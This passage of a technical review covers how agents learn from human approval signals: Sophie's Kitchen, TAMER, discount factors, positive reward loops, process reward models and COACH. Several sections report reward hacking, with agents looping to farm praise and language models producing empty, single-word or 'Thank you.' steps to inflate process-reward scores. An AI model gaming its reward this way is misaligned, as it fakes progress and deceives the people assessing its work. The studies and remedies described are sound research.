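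If people had been giving only feedback, their marked messages should have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for eight participants, fewer than half were. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at a clearer case, in which Sophie faced the shelf and someone sent a positive message about an empty bowl or tray on it. Sophie had done nothing with the object that deserved praise, so they interpreted such messages as hints to use it next. Fifteen of the 18 people sent at least one such message. In interviews, many said they had used marked messages to point Sophie to the next object.

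Some of this may come from the interface. Clicking on a bowl is a natural way to point at it, and several participants said they never understood what the marked messages meant to Sophie. People with two plain keys might give fewer hints, but they would have no way to show which key presses were hints, so an agent would misread every hint.

Delay models don't help when a signal is about a future action. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and the supervisor praises the bowl, meaning "pick this up next", Q-learning raises the value of putting down the spoon. A TAMER agent would also credit some past action, because f is zero for any delay under 0.2 seconds and a signal about a future action has a negative delay. Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER likewise gives zero weight to any action that starts after the signal.

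To address this, Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a second way to communicate. In the next version of the game, people still gave feedback with the left mouse button, but they could also right-click an object when Sophie was about to act, which told her to choose an action involving that object. In later experiments, published between 2006 and 2008, the agent learned significantly better on several measures when it could take this guidance. Adding a separate channel for general encouragement also made people less likely to use the feedback channel to cheer Sophie on. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's web page for the project, describes the game as groundwork for research on multiple channels for specialised feedback.

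Encouragement needed its own channel because people gave so much praise. On average, 69.8% of a participant's messages in the first study were positive. Thomaz and colleagues at first attributed this to Sophie's improvement, but most participants already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when she was still doing badly. Perhaps they thought praise would motivate her, or perhaps criticism seemed pointless because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it. Either way, a positive signal is weak evidence that an action was right.

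Separate channels require the designer to foresee what people will want to express, and the supervisor to sort out her intentions before she presses anything. She also has to see that the channel has an effect. Many participants tried marked messages at first, noticed that they had no special effect and used them less by the end.

Broekens concludes in *Robot Learning from Feedback* that human feedback cannot simply be equated with reward, because people mix judgements of past behaviour with anticipation and attempts to direct attention. In one of his examples, a cleaning robot breaks a vase and its user gets angry. Even though this feedback is plainly about the past, the user could be angry about the movement that knocked the vase over, the earlier decision to clean that shelf, or just the broken vase, and the timing of the anger is consistent with all three.

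### The third apology

Some judgements of a single action depend on more than that action and the current state. Suppose a customer tells a chatbot that their parcel is late. The state is "customer complains about the parcel", and one possible action is to apologise. The supervisor gives the first apology +1. When the customer complains again and the chatbot apologises again, she gives 0, meaning neither good nor bad. She gives a third apology −1, because by then the customer wants the parcel, not another apology.

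An approval model Ĥ(s, a) has to predict the same number for all three apologies, since the state and the action are the same each time. The prediction that minimizes total squared error is the average of the three approval values, 0. That prediction is wrong for the first and third apologies, and more data from the same supervisor won't improve it.

An agent that updates after every signal might start from a prediction of 0 and move halfway towards each label it receives. Its prediction then goes to 0.5, 0.25 and −0.375. When the next customer writes in, the agent predicts disapproval for a first apology, so it will prefer any untried action that it still predicts at 0. The supervisor was consistent throughout, but her rule depends on the number of apologies so far, which the state leaves out.

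A state can contain everything that determines what happens next and still lack something the supervisor cares about. Even if the task has the Markov property, her judgement may depend on information outside the state.

Real supervisors may judge this way too. In the kitchen study, participants sent more messages per action as training went on, after they realised that Sophie was learning from them, so the same action could earn more late in a session than early on. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for the effect directly in the ratings from Zhang and colleagues' 50 participants. They cut the recordings into clips of three consecutive images, each with the agent's actions and a rating, and used image-recognition software to place similar clips close together on a map. Neighbouring clips often had very different ratings, most clearly in two maze-searching games and less so in bowling.

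The map shows that ratings for similar behaviour disagree, which Ji and Chen take as a sign that people's standards shift. Early on, a supervisor rewards an agent for exploring at all, and later she expects it to head for the target. This fits what trainers do elsewhere, but the ratings would also be scattered if people were tired or distracted, or if three images were too few to show what they were judging.

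### Three repairs and what they cost

The direct fix is to add the missing history to the state. If the state includes the number of earlier apologies, the chatbot has three different states, and the model can learn +1, 0 and −1 without conflict. This works very well if the designer knows which part of the past matters. If she doesn't, she has to keep more of it, and the number of states grows quickly. Sophie's kitchen has about 10,000 states. If Sophie had five actions in each, remembering her last three actions would multiply that by up to 125, to more than a million, and a supervisor who gives a few hundred signals would never judge most of them. A record of recent actions also doesn't capture how demanding the supervisor has become over the past hour.

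The supervisor can instead judge a segment, which is a stretch of behaviour rather than a single step. A model trained on all three apologies as one unit can learn that the whole exchange was bad. Segments also suit judgements about a manoeuvre or its result far better than single actions do. But judging segments brings back the credit assignment problem, because one bad mark for the exchange doesn't show that the first apology was fine. The supervisor also produces less data, because a ten-step segment gets one label instead of up to ten.

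Ji and Chen try to recover some of that data by turning ratings into comparisons. They take ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds, and compare every pair, so that ten ratings yield 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, they count the clips as equally good. A reward model then learns to score the better clip in each pair higher. The reason for staying within five seconds is that the supervisor's standard has little time to move. If a rating is the clip's real quality r plus the supervisor's generosity b at that moment, then for clips A and B

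(r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B

and the generosity drops out.

When the original ratings were good, a reward model built this way trained agents better than one that predicted the ratings. A second version, which pools many supervisors' models by vote, worked well with all kinds of raters and beat an expert-designed reward in the harder games. Some of the second version's gain must come from the pooling.

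The subtraction only removes changes in the standard that affect everything equally. In Ji and Chen's example, a supervisor first favours exploration and later penalises it. Her early comparisons would rank exploring above heading straight for a target, and her late ones would do the reverse, so the new data would still contain the contradiction. The subtraction wouldn't help with the chatbot's apologies either. If all three fell into one window, the model would learn to rank an action above the same action in the same state.

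### Asking for reasons

The remaining fix is to let the supervisor explain. An agent can learn from "You've already said sorry twice" which feature of the situation mattered, even if the comment arrives ten seconds late. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied what people write without restrictions and how much an agent can learn from it.

First, 208 people formed 104 teams, each with a teacher and a learner. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects of different colours and shapes, worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see each object's value. Colour determined whether the value was positive or negative, and shape determined how large it was. After each round, the teacher could type whatever they liked.

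Sumers and colleagues used a trained classifier to sort the messages into judgements of what the learner had done ("Not a good move"), descriptions of what was valuable ("I think Yellow is bad") and instructions about what the learner should have done ("Top left would have been better"). Judgements appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%, with some rounds containing more than one of these. Instructions were probably rare because spelling out the best route is harder than naming a good colour.

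To learn from such messages, an agent turns each one into a number for its sentiment, ζ, and a list f of the features it is about. It then looks for values w, one for each kind of object, that explain the sentiment:

ζ ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The form of the message determines f. A judgement is about everything the agent just collected, an instruction is about the objects the agent should have collected, and a description is about the objects it names.

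An example shows why the distinction matters. Say the robot picks up three pink squares and one yellow circle, the teacher writes "good job", and the software scores this as +5. The features are then 0.75 for pink squares and 0.25 for yellow circles, and the agent has to satisfy

0.75 × w(pink square) + 0.25 × w(yellow circle) ≈ 5

The praise is consistent with values of 5 for both kinds, and also with 10 for pink squares and −10 for yellow circles. It can't show which set of values is right, for the same reason that a key press can't show which of two actions the teacher approved of if they always occur together. If the teacher adds that yellow is bad, most of the ambiguity disappears.

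Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners and paired them with 148 new teachers. The "literal" learner applied the method described above. The "pragmatic" learner also assumed that a bare mention such as "pink circles" is meant as praise, and that anything a teacher doesn't mention is probably not worth collecting. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the earlier human conversations to predict the values directly. On average, the literal learner got 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had got 44.3%, helped somewhat by seeing their score after every round, which the software did not see.

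Sumers and colleagues also compared the forms of feedback by giving the learners one form at a time, with messages drawn at random from all the human teams. The pragmatic learner reached 58.2% of the highest score from descriptions alone, 50.4% from judgements and 31.7% from instructions. Judgements did better than one might expect from how little they specify, because over many rounds with different objects, the good objects appear repeatedly in praised collections and the regression can identify them.

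Giving reasons takes the supervisor time. The teachers typed theirs between rounds, with no time limit, but nobody could type a reason for each action of a car that acts seven times a second. Using reasons also requires software that can link words to what they refer to. Sumers and colleagues wrote lists of synonyms for a handful of colours and shapes, and matched phrases such as "top left" to corners of the screen. Their neural network still had trouble with negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. Language models have since made this kind of parsing much easier, but an agent can only use a reason if its model has a feature for what the reason describes. For example, a chatbot can't learn from being told that it has apologised too many times if its model has no feature that counts apologies.

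People also don't always give reasons when they can. Teachers tended to describe the valuable objects at first, while the learner was doing badly, and then switched to plain praise as the scores rose. They went back to describing the objects when one round went poorly for most learners. An agent that depends on explanations will therefore get fewer of them as it improves, and will have to learn the finer points from praise like "good job".

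## Should an agent add up approval over time or maximise it one action at a time?

An agent's designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should look when it uses a supervisor's approval, and sets this with the discount factor, γ. TAMER uses γ = 0, while programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier researchers who trained agents on human approval had all discounted the future more heavily than usual, a pattern nobody had remarked on or explained. Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75. The highest value, 0.99, belonged to an agent that made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so approval one second ahead counted for only about 13% as much as immediate approval.

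### What looking ahead offers

If approval serves as reward, the formula for an action's value becomes:

Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

With γ = 0 the second term disappears, and the approval model Ĥ is already an action-value function. The agent doesn't need to plan, and its designer can use supervised learning's established tools for choosing features and comparing models. The drawback is that the model represents only what to do in each state, not the supervisor's goal, so she has to teach the agent each step towards it.

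With a high γ, the supervisor can teach the goal and leave the route to the agent. Suppose the corridor robot's supervisor presses "good" only when it reaches the goal. Once the robot has learned this and knows where its moves lead, it can work backwards from the goal. With γ = 0.9 and the goal three steps to the right, going right is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Going left first delays the reward by two steps, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A myopic robot in the same cell predicts 0 for both moves, so it has no reason to prefer either.

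Knox and Stone expected two further benefits from adding up approval over time. An agent that has learned the goal might find a better route than the supervisor knows, and it can look for another route if something blocks the usual one. Both benefits depend on the supervisor's signals adding up in favour of the goal, which they often don't.

### A loop that pays better than the goal

The corridor's original supervisor gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. This is a sensible way to train a myopic robot, which goes right in every cell.

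Now let the robot maximise its return, and put it in the cell next to the goal. If it steps right, it earns 1 and the attempt ends. It could also step left, step right again, and repeat this for ever. Call the return from this loop L. The robot earns −0.5 now and +1 one step later, and is then back where it started:

L = −0.5 + γ + γ²L

L = (γ − 0.5) ÷ (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Return from finishing | Return from looping for ever |
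|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Once the discount factor γ passes about 0.82, looping gives a higher return than finishing. A robot that maximises its return perfectly will then never reach the goal, because it will keep repeating a positive circuit, a loop whose total reward is positive. The supervisor meant her praise as "that's the right way", but reaching the goal ends the attempt, so the robot gets no more praise.

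The trainer could break the loop. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe two ways to do this for a dog that runs back and forth along a garden path to collect biscuits. Its owner can reward it only when it enters the house, or can punish it for running back, severely enough to cancel out the biscuits. In the corridor, −1 for each step to the left would be enough at any γ. Extra praise for reaching the goal is a much weaker remedy. At γ = 0.99 the last step would have to earn more than 24.6, or about 25 presses of a key worth +1, and at γ = 1 no finite amount would be enough.

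### People praise more than they blame

A supervisor who carefully balanced praise and blame would create few positive circuits, but most people give more praise than blame. Sophie's teachers mostly praised her even while she was doing badly. Knox and Stone added up the signals from 27 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and the 19 who had trained the Mountain Car agents. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

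Even if people give more praise than punishment overall, there may be no loop of actions that earns the agent a net reward, because it may be punished for going back to repeat the praised steps. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested directly for such a loop. People watched virtual dogs make single moves in a small garden and rated each move. For 36 of 39 people, the ratings for six moves that led back to the starting point added up to a net reward. In a second experiment, people taught one dog over eight game days and watched it walk the whole loop on the last day. A smaller majority, 24 of 37, gave the loop a net reward.

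### What happened when agents added approval up

Knox and Stone first tried different discount factors on the 19 approval models from the original Mountain Car study. They kept each model fixed and used it as the reward for a Sarsa agent that could look up to three steps ahead. The agent learned for 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, meaning that the car never got to the top in time in the last 500 attempts. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the same result. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles. Many agents had driven well early in training and got worse as they became better at maximising approval.

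These trainers had taught myopic agents, however, and might have signalled differently to an agent that looked ahead. To find out, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could plan while a person was still training it. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, named the algorithm VI-TAMER. It learns the approval model in the same way as TAMER, and alongside this it runs value iteration, a standard planning method that repeats one update for every state:

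V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

The agent then takes the action with the highest value of the same expression in its current state. It has to know where each action leads, but a key press can change its plans almost at once, because VI-TAMER updated all the states about 40 times between actions. If such an agent behaves badly, the cause is the objective rather than slow learning.

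Online workers trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route from the start took 19 moves. They used two keys, worth +1 and −1. They watched video instructions and practised first, but nobody told them the keys' numerical values, and they decided for themselves what to reward and punish. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 10 people trained an agent with γ = 0, 8 with 0.7, 10 with 0.9, 7 with 0.99 and 7 with 1.

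Success fell steadily as γ rose. Knox and Stone compared how many agents in each group reached the water all five times, using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006), and the difference between 0 and 0.9 was also significant (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant (p = 0.44), but with 10 and 8 people in those groups, the test could have detected only a large effect.

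The trainers adapted their feedback to the agent. Everyone who taught a myopic agent gave more praise than blame, whereas most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more blame. One person in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Most of the far-sighted agents still failed. In every group, the agents that never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than all the others, so more praise did not simply reflect more success.

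Because the maze had few cells, Knox and Stone could search each finished approval model for positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83%), including half of those from people who gave mostly blame. An agent that maximised its return under any of these 35 models at γ = 1 would avoid the water for ever.

### The same fault in written reasoning

A version of this problem arises when language models learn from approval of single steps. A process reward model is an approval model that scores each reasoning step in a written solution to, say, a mathematics problem. Some developers add these scores up and train a language model to maximise the total.

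Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model to maximise the sum of the scores for its reasoning steps, plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. In one solution, steps such as "Understand pattern" scored above 0.9 and the filler at the end scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but every positive score raised the total, which came to 146. The model solved fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers.

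Gao and colleagues propose two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and then replaces anything above 0 with 0. If the corridor's supervisor used a threshold of 1, a step right would earn 0 and a step left −1.5, so pacing up and down would only lose points. Delta rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most terms cancel when the agent adds them up. Both remedies put a ceiling on the total and made training more stable.

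In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on human judgements of individual steps. They scored a solution by its worst step instead of the sum, so adding another good step couldn't raise the score. In the corridor, stepping left would lower the robot's score to −0.5, while finishing would score 1. When they used the sum, training collapsed at training step 25 because the language model learned to write high-scoring plans without solving the problem. By training step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the average rose to 49.3%.

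Using the minimum step reward can also be exploited, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to contain a bad one. Around training step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you." or with nothing, and the process reward model scored these answers highly. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this, and the average rose to 53.3%.

Averaging can be exploited in similar ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that a model rewarded partly for its average step score split simple operations into many tiny correct steps. Under another scheme, which divided the reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for critiques resembling human ones learned to repeat the same critique. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right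 verdict fell. Any rule for combining approvals influences how many steps the agent takes, whether or not the supervisor has a preference about that.

### Taking away the end of the task

Clip works in the corridor because it lowers every reward. In a task that ends, the general level of reward strongly affects the agent's incentive to finish. If a supervisor adds 0.5 to every signal, a long attempt gains more than a short one, so the agent has more reason to put off finishing. Subtracting 0.5 gives it more reason to finish quickly.

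In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out a related weakness of rewards learned from comparisons. When someone compares two clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally, so her choices can't reveal the constant, although it may determine whether the agent ever finishes. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues used the same learned function in two ways, as a reward to add up and as a score to maximise one action at a time. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those they could predict which use would do better from whether the agent should finish and whether the highest-reward loop had a positive or negative total.

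Knox and Stone removed the cause of the problem by making the task continuing. When the robot reaches the water, it is returned to the start, and its calculation of future reward carries on into the next round, so reaching the goal no longer means losing future praise.

If the goal instead leads back to the start, a robot that always goes right earns 1 per step for ever. At γ = 0.99 this is now worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, against 24.6 for the loop. If the supervisor adds c to every signal, every policy's return rises by the same amount, c ÷ (1 − γ), so their ranking no longer changes. At γ = 1, however, the returns from always going right and from looping are both infinite, so the robot can't compare them.

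Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 20 to 23 people per group after exclusions. Agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the 0.99 group had the highest share of agents that reached the water all five times. Its lead over the γ = 1 group was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. Praise was no longer associated with failure, and in the groups with γ of 0.9 or less, the more successful agents had received a higher ratio of praise to blame. Knox and Stone describe the 0.99 group as the first agents to learn successfully from live human reward while looking far ahead.

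### Did the far-sighted agents learn the goal?

Planning and myopic agents succeeded equally in the maze, and myopic agents are much simpler, so the argument for planning depends on how the agents perform when the situation changes. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned to reach the water reliably and tested them without a supervisor in two new situations, for 100 steps each.

In the first test, each agent started from ten cells off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited. Agents trained with higher discount factors found the water more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached it from all ten cells. Some of these agents may have visited more of the maze during training, so planning may not fully explain their success.

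The second test blocked the shortest route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, as did one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1, but none with γ at 0 or 0.7. This is better evidence that the supervisors had conveyed something about the goal, because remembering the right move in each cell was no longer enough. Still, ten of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 failed, in a maze of only 30 cells. Many supervisors probably praised each correct move along the route, and an agent that adds up this praise does not necessarily learn to head for the water.

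### When the agent can't plan over the whole task

VI-TAMER could update every state 40 times per action because the maze had only 30 states. In larger tasks, an agent usually has to concentrate on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version that does this by simulating paths of up to 40 steps from the agent's current position and updating only the values along them. They set γ to 0.99 and kept the maze as a continuing task.

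The change made the agents perform much worse. VI-TAMER agents first reached the water after 93 steps on average, and the new agents after 272. Far fewer of the new agents reached it ten times before training ended (p = 0.0001). Knox and Stone again attribute this to the surplus of praise. All values start at 0. States near the agent get most of the updates, and their values rise because most of the signals are positive. Distant states, such as the water, look worse because they stay at 0 until the agent visits them. The agent therefore remains where it is and updates the nearby states even more.

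Higher starting values for unvisited states would push the agent to explore. But the agent would spend a long time doing things the supervisor had just criticised, and she might conclude that it was ignoring her feedback. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but they didn't test this.

Making the task continuing gave these agents no clear advantage in the maze. It helped more in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone reran the 19 fixed approval models with the car returning to the start whenever it reached the top. Performance improved at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per attempt at 0.99, but was still poor above 0.9. Agents did best at 0.7, where they beat the myopic agent by only 8 steps, a difference that could easily be chance.

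A last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. Like the water, the pit sent the robot back to the start. In the plain maze, when attempts end at the water, a supervisor can punish every action and the robot will hurry to the water to end the punishment. With the pit added, this would fail because the robot would hurry into the pit instead. VI-TAMER with a continuing task again did best, and far better than VI-TAMER with separate attempts (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times).

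When attempts were separate, the agent with limited planning beat VI-TAMER on the same measure (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect this was because it was worse at finding positive circuits. If the objective is wrong, a weaker planner can perform the task better.

### Choosing a discount factor

Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for present applications if a supervisor might want to teach a task with a goal. They consider far-sighted learning more promising as a subject for research, and advise anyone who tries it to make the task continuing. Good evidence supports their recommendation of myopic learning. Myopic agents succeeded with ordinary, over-generous trainers, and it makes no difference to them whether a task ends. The far-sighted agents matched them only when the task was continuing, small enough to plan over completely, and governed by known rules.

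The evidence for adding up approval over time comes from only 19 agents in one maze, but it does point to a real drawback of maximising approval one action at a time. The supervisor has to know a good route, judge the steps along it, and teach a new one when something blocks the old one. This is little work for a short, stable task, but a household robot whose owners keep moving the furniture could need supervision indefinitely.

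Chatbot developers have often made the myopic choice without arguing for it. Knox and colleagues observe that the methods used to train ChatGPT and several other systems treated each reply as a complete task, in effect setting γ to 0 for the conversation. They call this decision unexplained, since people normally add up reward over a whole task, yet it worked remarkably well. Knox and Stone had already concluded from their first experiments that if γ = 0 turns out to be right in general, "human reward" may be the wrong name for what supervisors give.

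## Is approval a reward, a comparison with current behaviour, or evidence about the right action?

Knox and Stone's doubt about the name "human reward" raises the question of what a supervisor means when she signals +1. An agent can treat the signal as a reward to collect, as a measure of how much the action improved on the agent's usual behaviour, or as evidence about which action she wants. If the agent makes only one choice, such as whether to press a lever, it ends up behaving the same way under all three interpretations. The differences appear when a task takes several steps or the agent's behaviour changes during training.

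### Incentives or messages?

Psychologists have often treated teaching with rewards as the reverse of learning from them, with the teacher choosing rewards so that a learner who maximises them will behave as she wants. Ho and colleagues considered whether people instead use rewards and punishments to tell the learner if an action was right. To distinguish the two, they used positive circuits, which are loops of actions that bring the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward. A teacher who is setting incentives should avoid such loops, or remove them once the learner exploits them, but a teacher who is sending messages has no reason to.

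The experiments used a grid of nine tiles, four of which were garden. A virtual dog had to walk up the left side and along the top to the house, which took four steps, without entering the garden. In the first experiment, people rated 24 moves, each by a different dog, so no dog's history could affect its rating. Nearly all 39 people created a positive circuit. Yet 35 of them said afterwards that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they apparently understood that the dog would enjoy the circuit.

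Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 more people because a biscuit might seem like an incentive, while "good dog" might seem like a message. Half gave feedback on a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other half could only scold or praise. Positive circuits appeared in the ratings of 36 of 40 people in one group and 35 of 40 in the other.

In the last set of experiments, the learners responded to feedback. Three versions, with 180 people each, used six learning algorithms. Four maximised total feedback. The other two treated each signal as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind, so praising a step made every policy containing that step more likely. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The other four walked around collecting praise. The result was the same when the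 learner was a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

The reward-maximising learners could be taught. In simulations, all six algorithms learned from a fixed schedule that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden. But people didn't switch to a schedule like this, and they praised correct steps along the path about as much when the learner was exploiting the praise as when it wasn't. This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze experiments, where trainers of far-sighted agents gave more blame than praise. The two results are compatible if those trainers saw more bad steps to punish, because Ho and colleagues compared only the praise for good steps.

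People seem to think of punishment similarly. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

The message varied between people, though. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people praised steps that were correct for the task and punished the rest. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that this second group may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route. An agent that took their praise to mean "this is the best move from here" would often be wrong.

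### The same step, praised and then criticised

A teacher's feedback can also depend on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with the virtual dog and the slider from −50 to 50. Participants had to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green tiles. They learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad" (it walked straight through the green tiles), "alright" (it avoided them but took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route).

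Each dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, whatever feedback it had received. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings for the first step of that round, which was the same in all three groups:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in both other groups. Trainer fatigue can't explain why the same step gets praise from one group and criticism from another, though it can explain why people give less feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues call feedback that varies in this way policy-dependent and propose the advantage function as a model of it.

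Suppose the agent has three actions in some state, with Q-values of 0, 5 and 10, and always behaves well afterwards, so that these values stay fixed. The middle action's advantage then depends on what the agent usually does:

| Agent's usual choice | Value of the state, V | Advantage of the middle action |
|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Middle action | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Best action | 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

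A supervisor who signals advantage therefore praises the middle action while it improves on the agent's current behaviour, gives no feedback when it becomes a habit, and criticises it once the agent has learned a better action. Animal trainers deliberately teach this way.

The dog experiment fits this model only in part. When an alright dog takes its usual detour, the step's advantage is 0 because the dog is behaving as it always does, but people gave the step −18.3, significantly below zero. Under the model, people whose dog had been good should have rated the same step lowest, but they didn't. Ho and colleagues found a deviation in the other direction when 41 people trained a dog that walked the correct route perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise for the correct steps shrank but was still clearly positive at the end, at about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, when the advantage would have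 been 0. People seem to judge an action partly by the agent's record and partly by a fixed standard, and the advantage function captures only the comparison with the record.

### How COACH learns from advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), for a supervisor who signals advantage. It uses each signal to change the policy's parameters, θ, directly, without a model of approval.

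The update comes from the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return, ρ, rises fastest:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × Qπ(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and ∇π(a | s) is the change in θ that makes action a more probable. The formula weights this change by the action's value, so probability shifts from bad actions to good ones.

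An agent can't compute the sums, because it sees one state and tries one action at a time. It can estimate them by sampling. The states it meets already occur in roughly the right proportions. Within a state, however, it tries its favourite actions more often, which would give them too much weight. Dividing by the action's probability corrects this. With f for the supervisor's signal, the update is

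θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(a | s) ÷ π(a | s)

If the feedback f equals Qπ(s, a) on average, the updates follow the gradient on average. This remains true if the supervisor subtracts any amount v(s) that is the same for every action in the state. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0 and v(s) has no effect on the average update. Subtracting the state's value turns Q into the advantage, so a supervisor can give the advantage directly as feedback.

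In ordinary actor-critic algorithms, a learned critic estimates after each step how much better or worse things went than expected, and the actor, which is the policy, changes accordingly. On average, this estimate equals the advantage. COACH drops the critic and uses the supervisor's signal in place of its estimate.

In the corridor, the policy could have a single number θ, with

π(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ))

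For this policy, ∇π ÷ π is 1 − π(right) after a step right and −π(right) after a step left. If θ starts at 0, both actions have a probability of 50%. With α = 1, stepping right and getting +1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of going right to 62%. If the robot instead steps left and gets −0.5, the two minus signs cancel, so θ rises to 0.25 and the probability of going right becomes 56%.

### What the convergence result assumes

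COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The proof assumes that the supervisor's signal equals, on average, the action's value under the agent's current policy, plus or minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. COACH therefore still converges if the supervisor makes random mistakes that average out, or rates every action in a state too highly by the same amount.

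This is still hard for the supervisor, who has to judge where an action will lead given how this agent will behave afterwards, including its later mistakes. If a chess teacher praises a sacrifice because she could win from there, but her pupil would lose, she is judging the move by her own policy instead of the pupil's. MacGlashan and colleagues say that the supervisor would strictly need to look inside the learner. In practice, she estimates its policy by watching. People can do some of this. When Ho and colleagues asked participants to rate a dog's ability after each day, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the dog's real ability, but judgements of how much it had improved since the day before were much less accurate (0.44).

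Not every supervisor will signal advantage, so Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied other kinds of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They found that COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor, γ. For example, if the supervisor signals the task's immediate rewards, COACH behaves as if γ were 1, even when the task's γ is lower. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each signal by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. They prove that E-COACH converges whether the supervisor signals immediate reward, advantage, or simply 1 for the action she wants and 0 for any other.

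The proof for the last kind of feedback sums the signals over infinitely many steps, so it doesn't cover tasks that end at the goal. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a robot next to the goal would receive a total of 1 for finishing and about 4.7 for pacing left and right forever. E-COACH maximises this sum, so it would still run into positive circuits with this supervisor.

### Crediting earlier actions

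Praise often comes after a run of good decisions, so COACH keeps an eligibility trace, e, a fading record of what the agent has recently done:

e ← λe + ∇π(a | s) ÷ π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the trace fades. With λ = 0, only one action gets credit. The version for robots adds each action to the trace a few steps late to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

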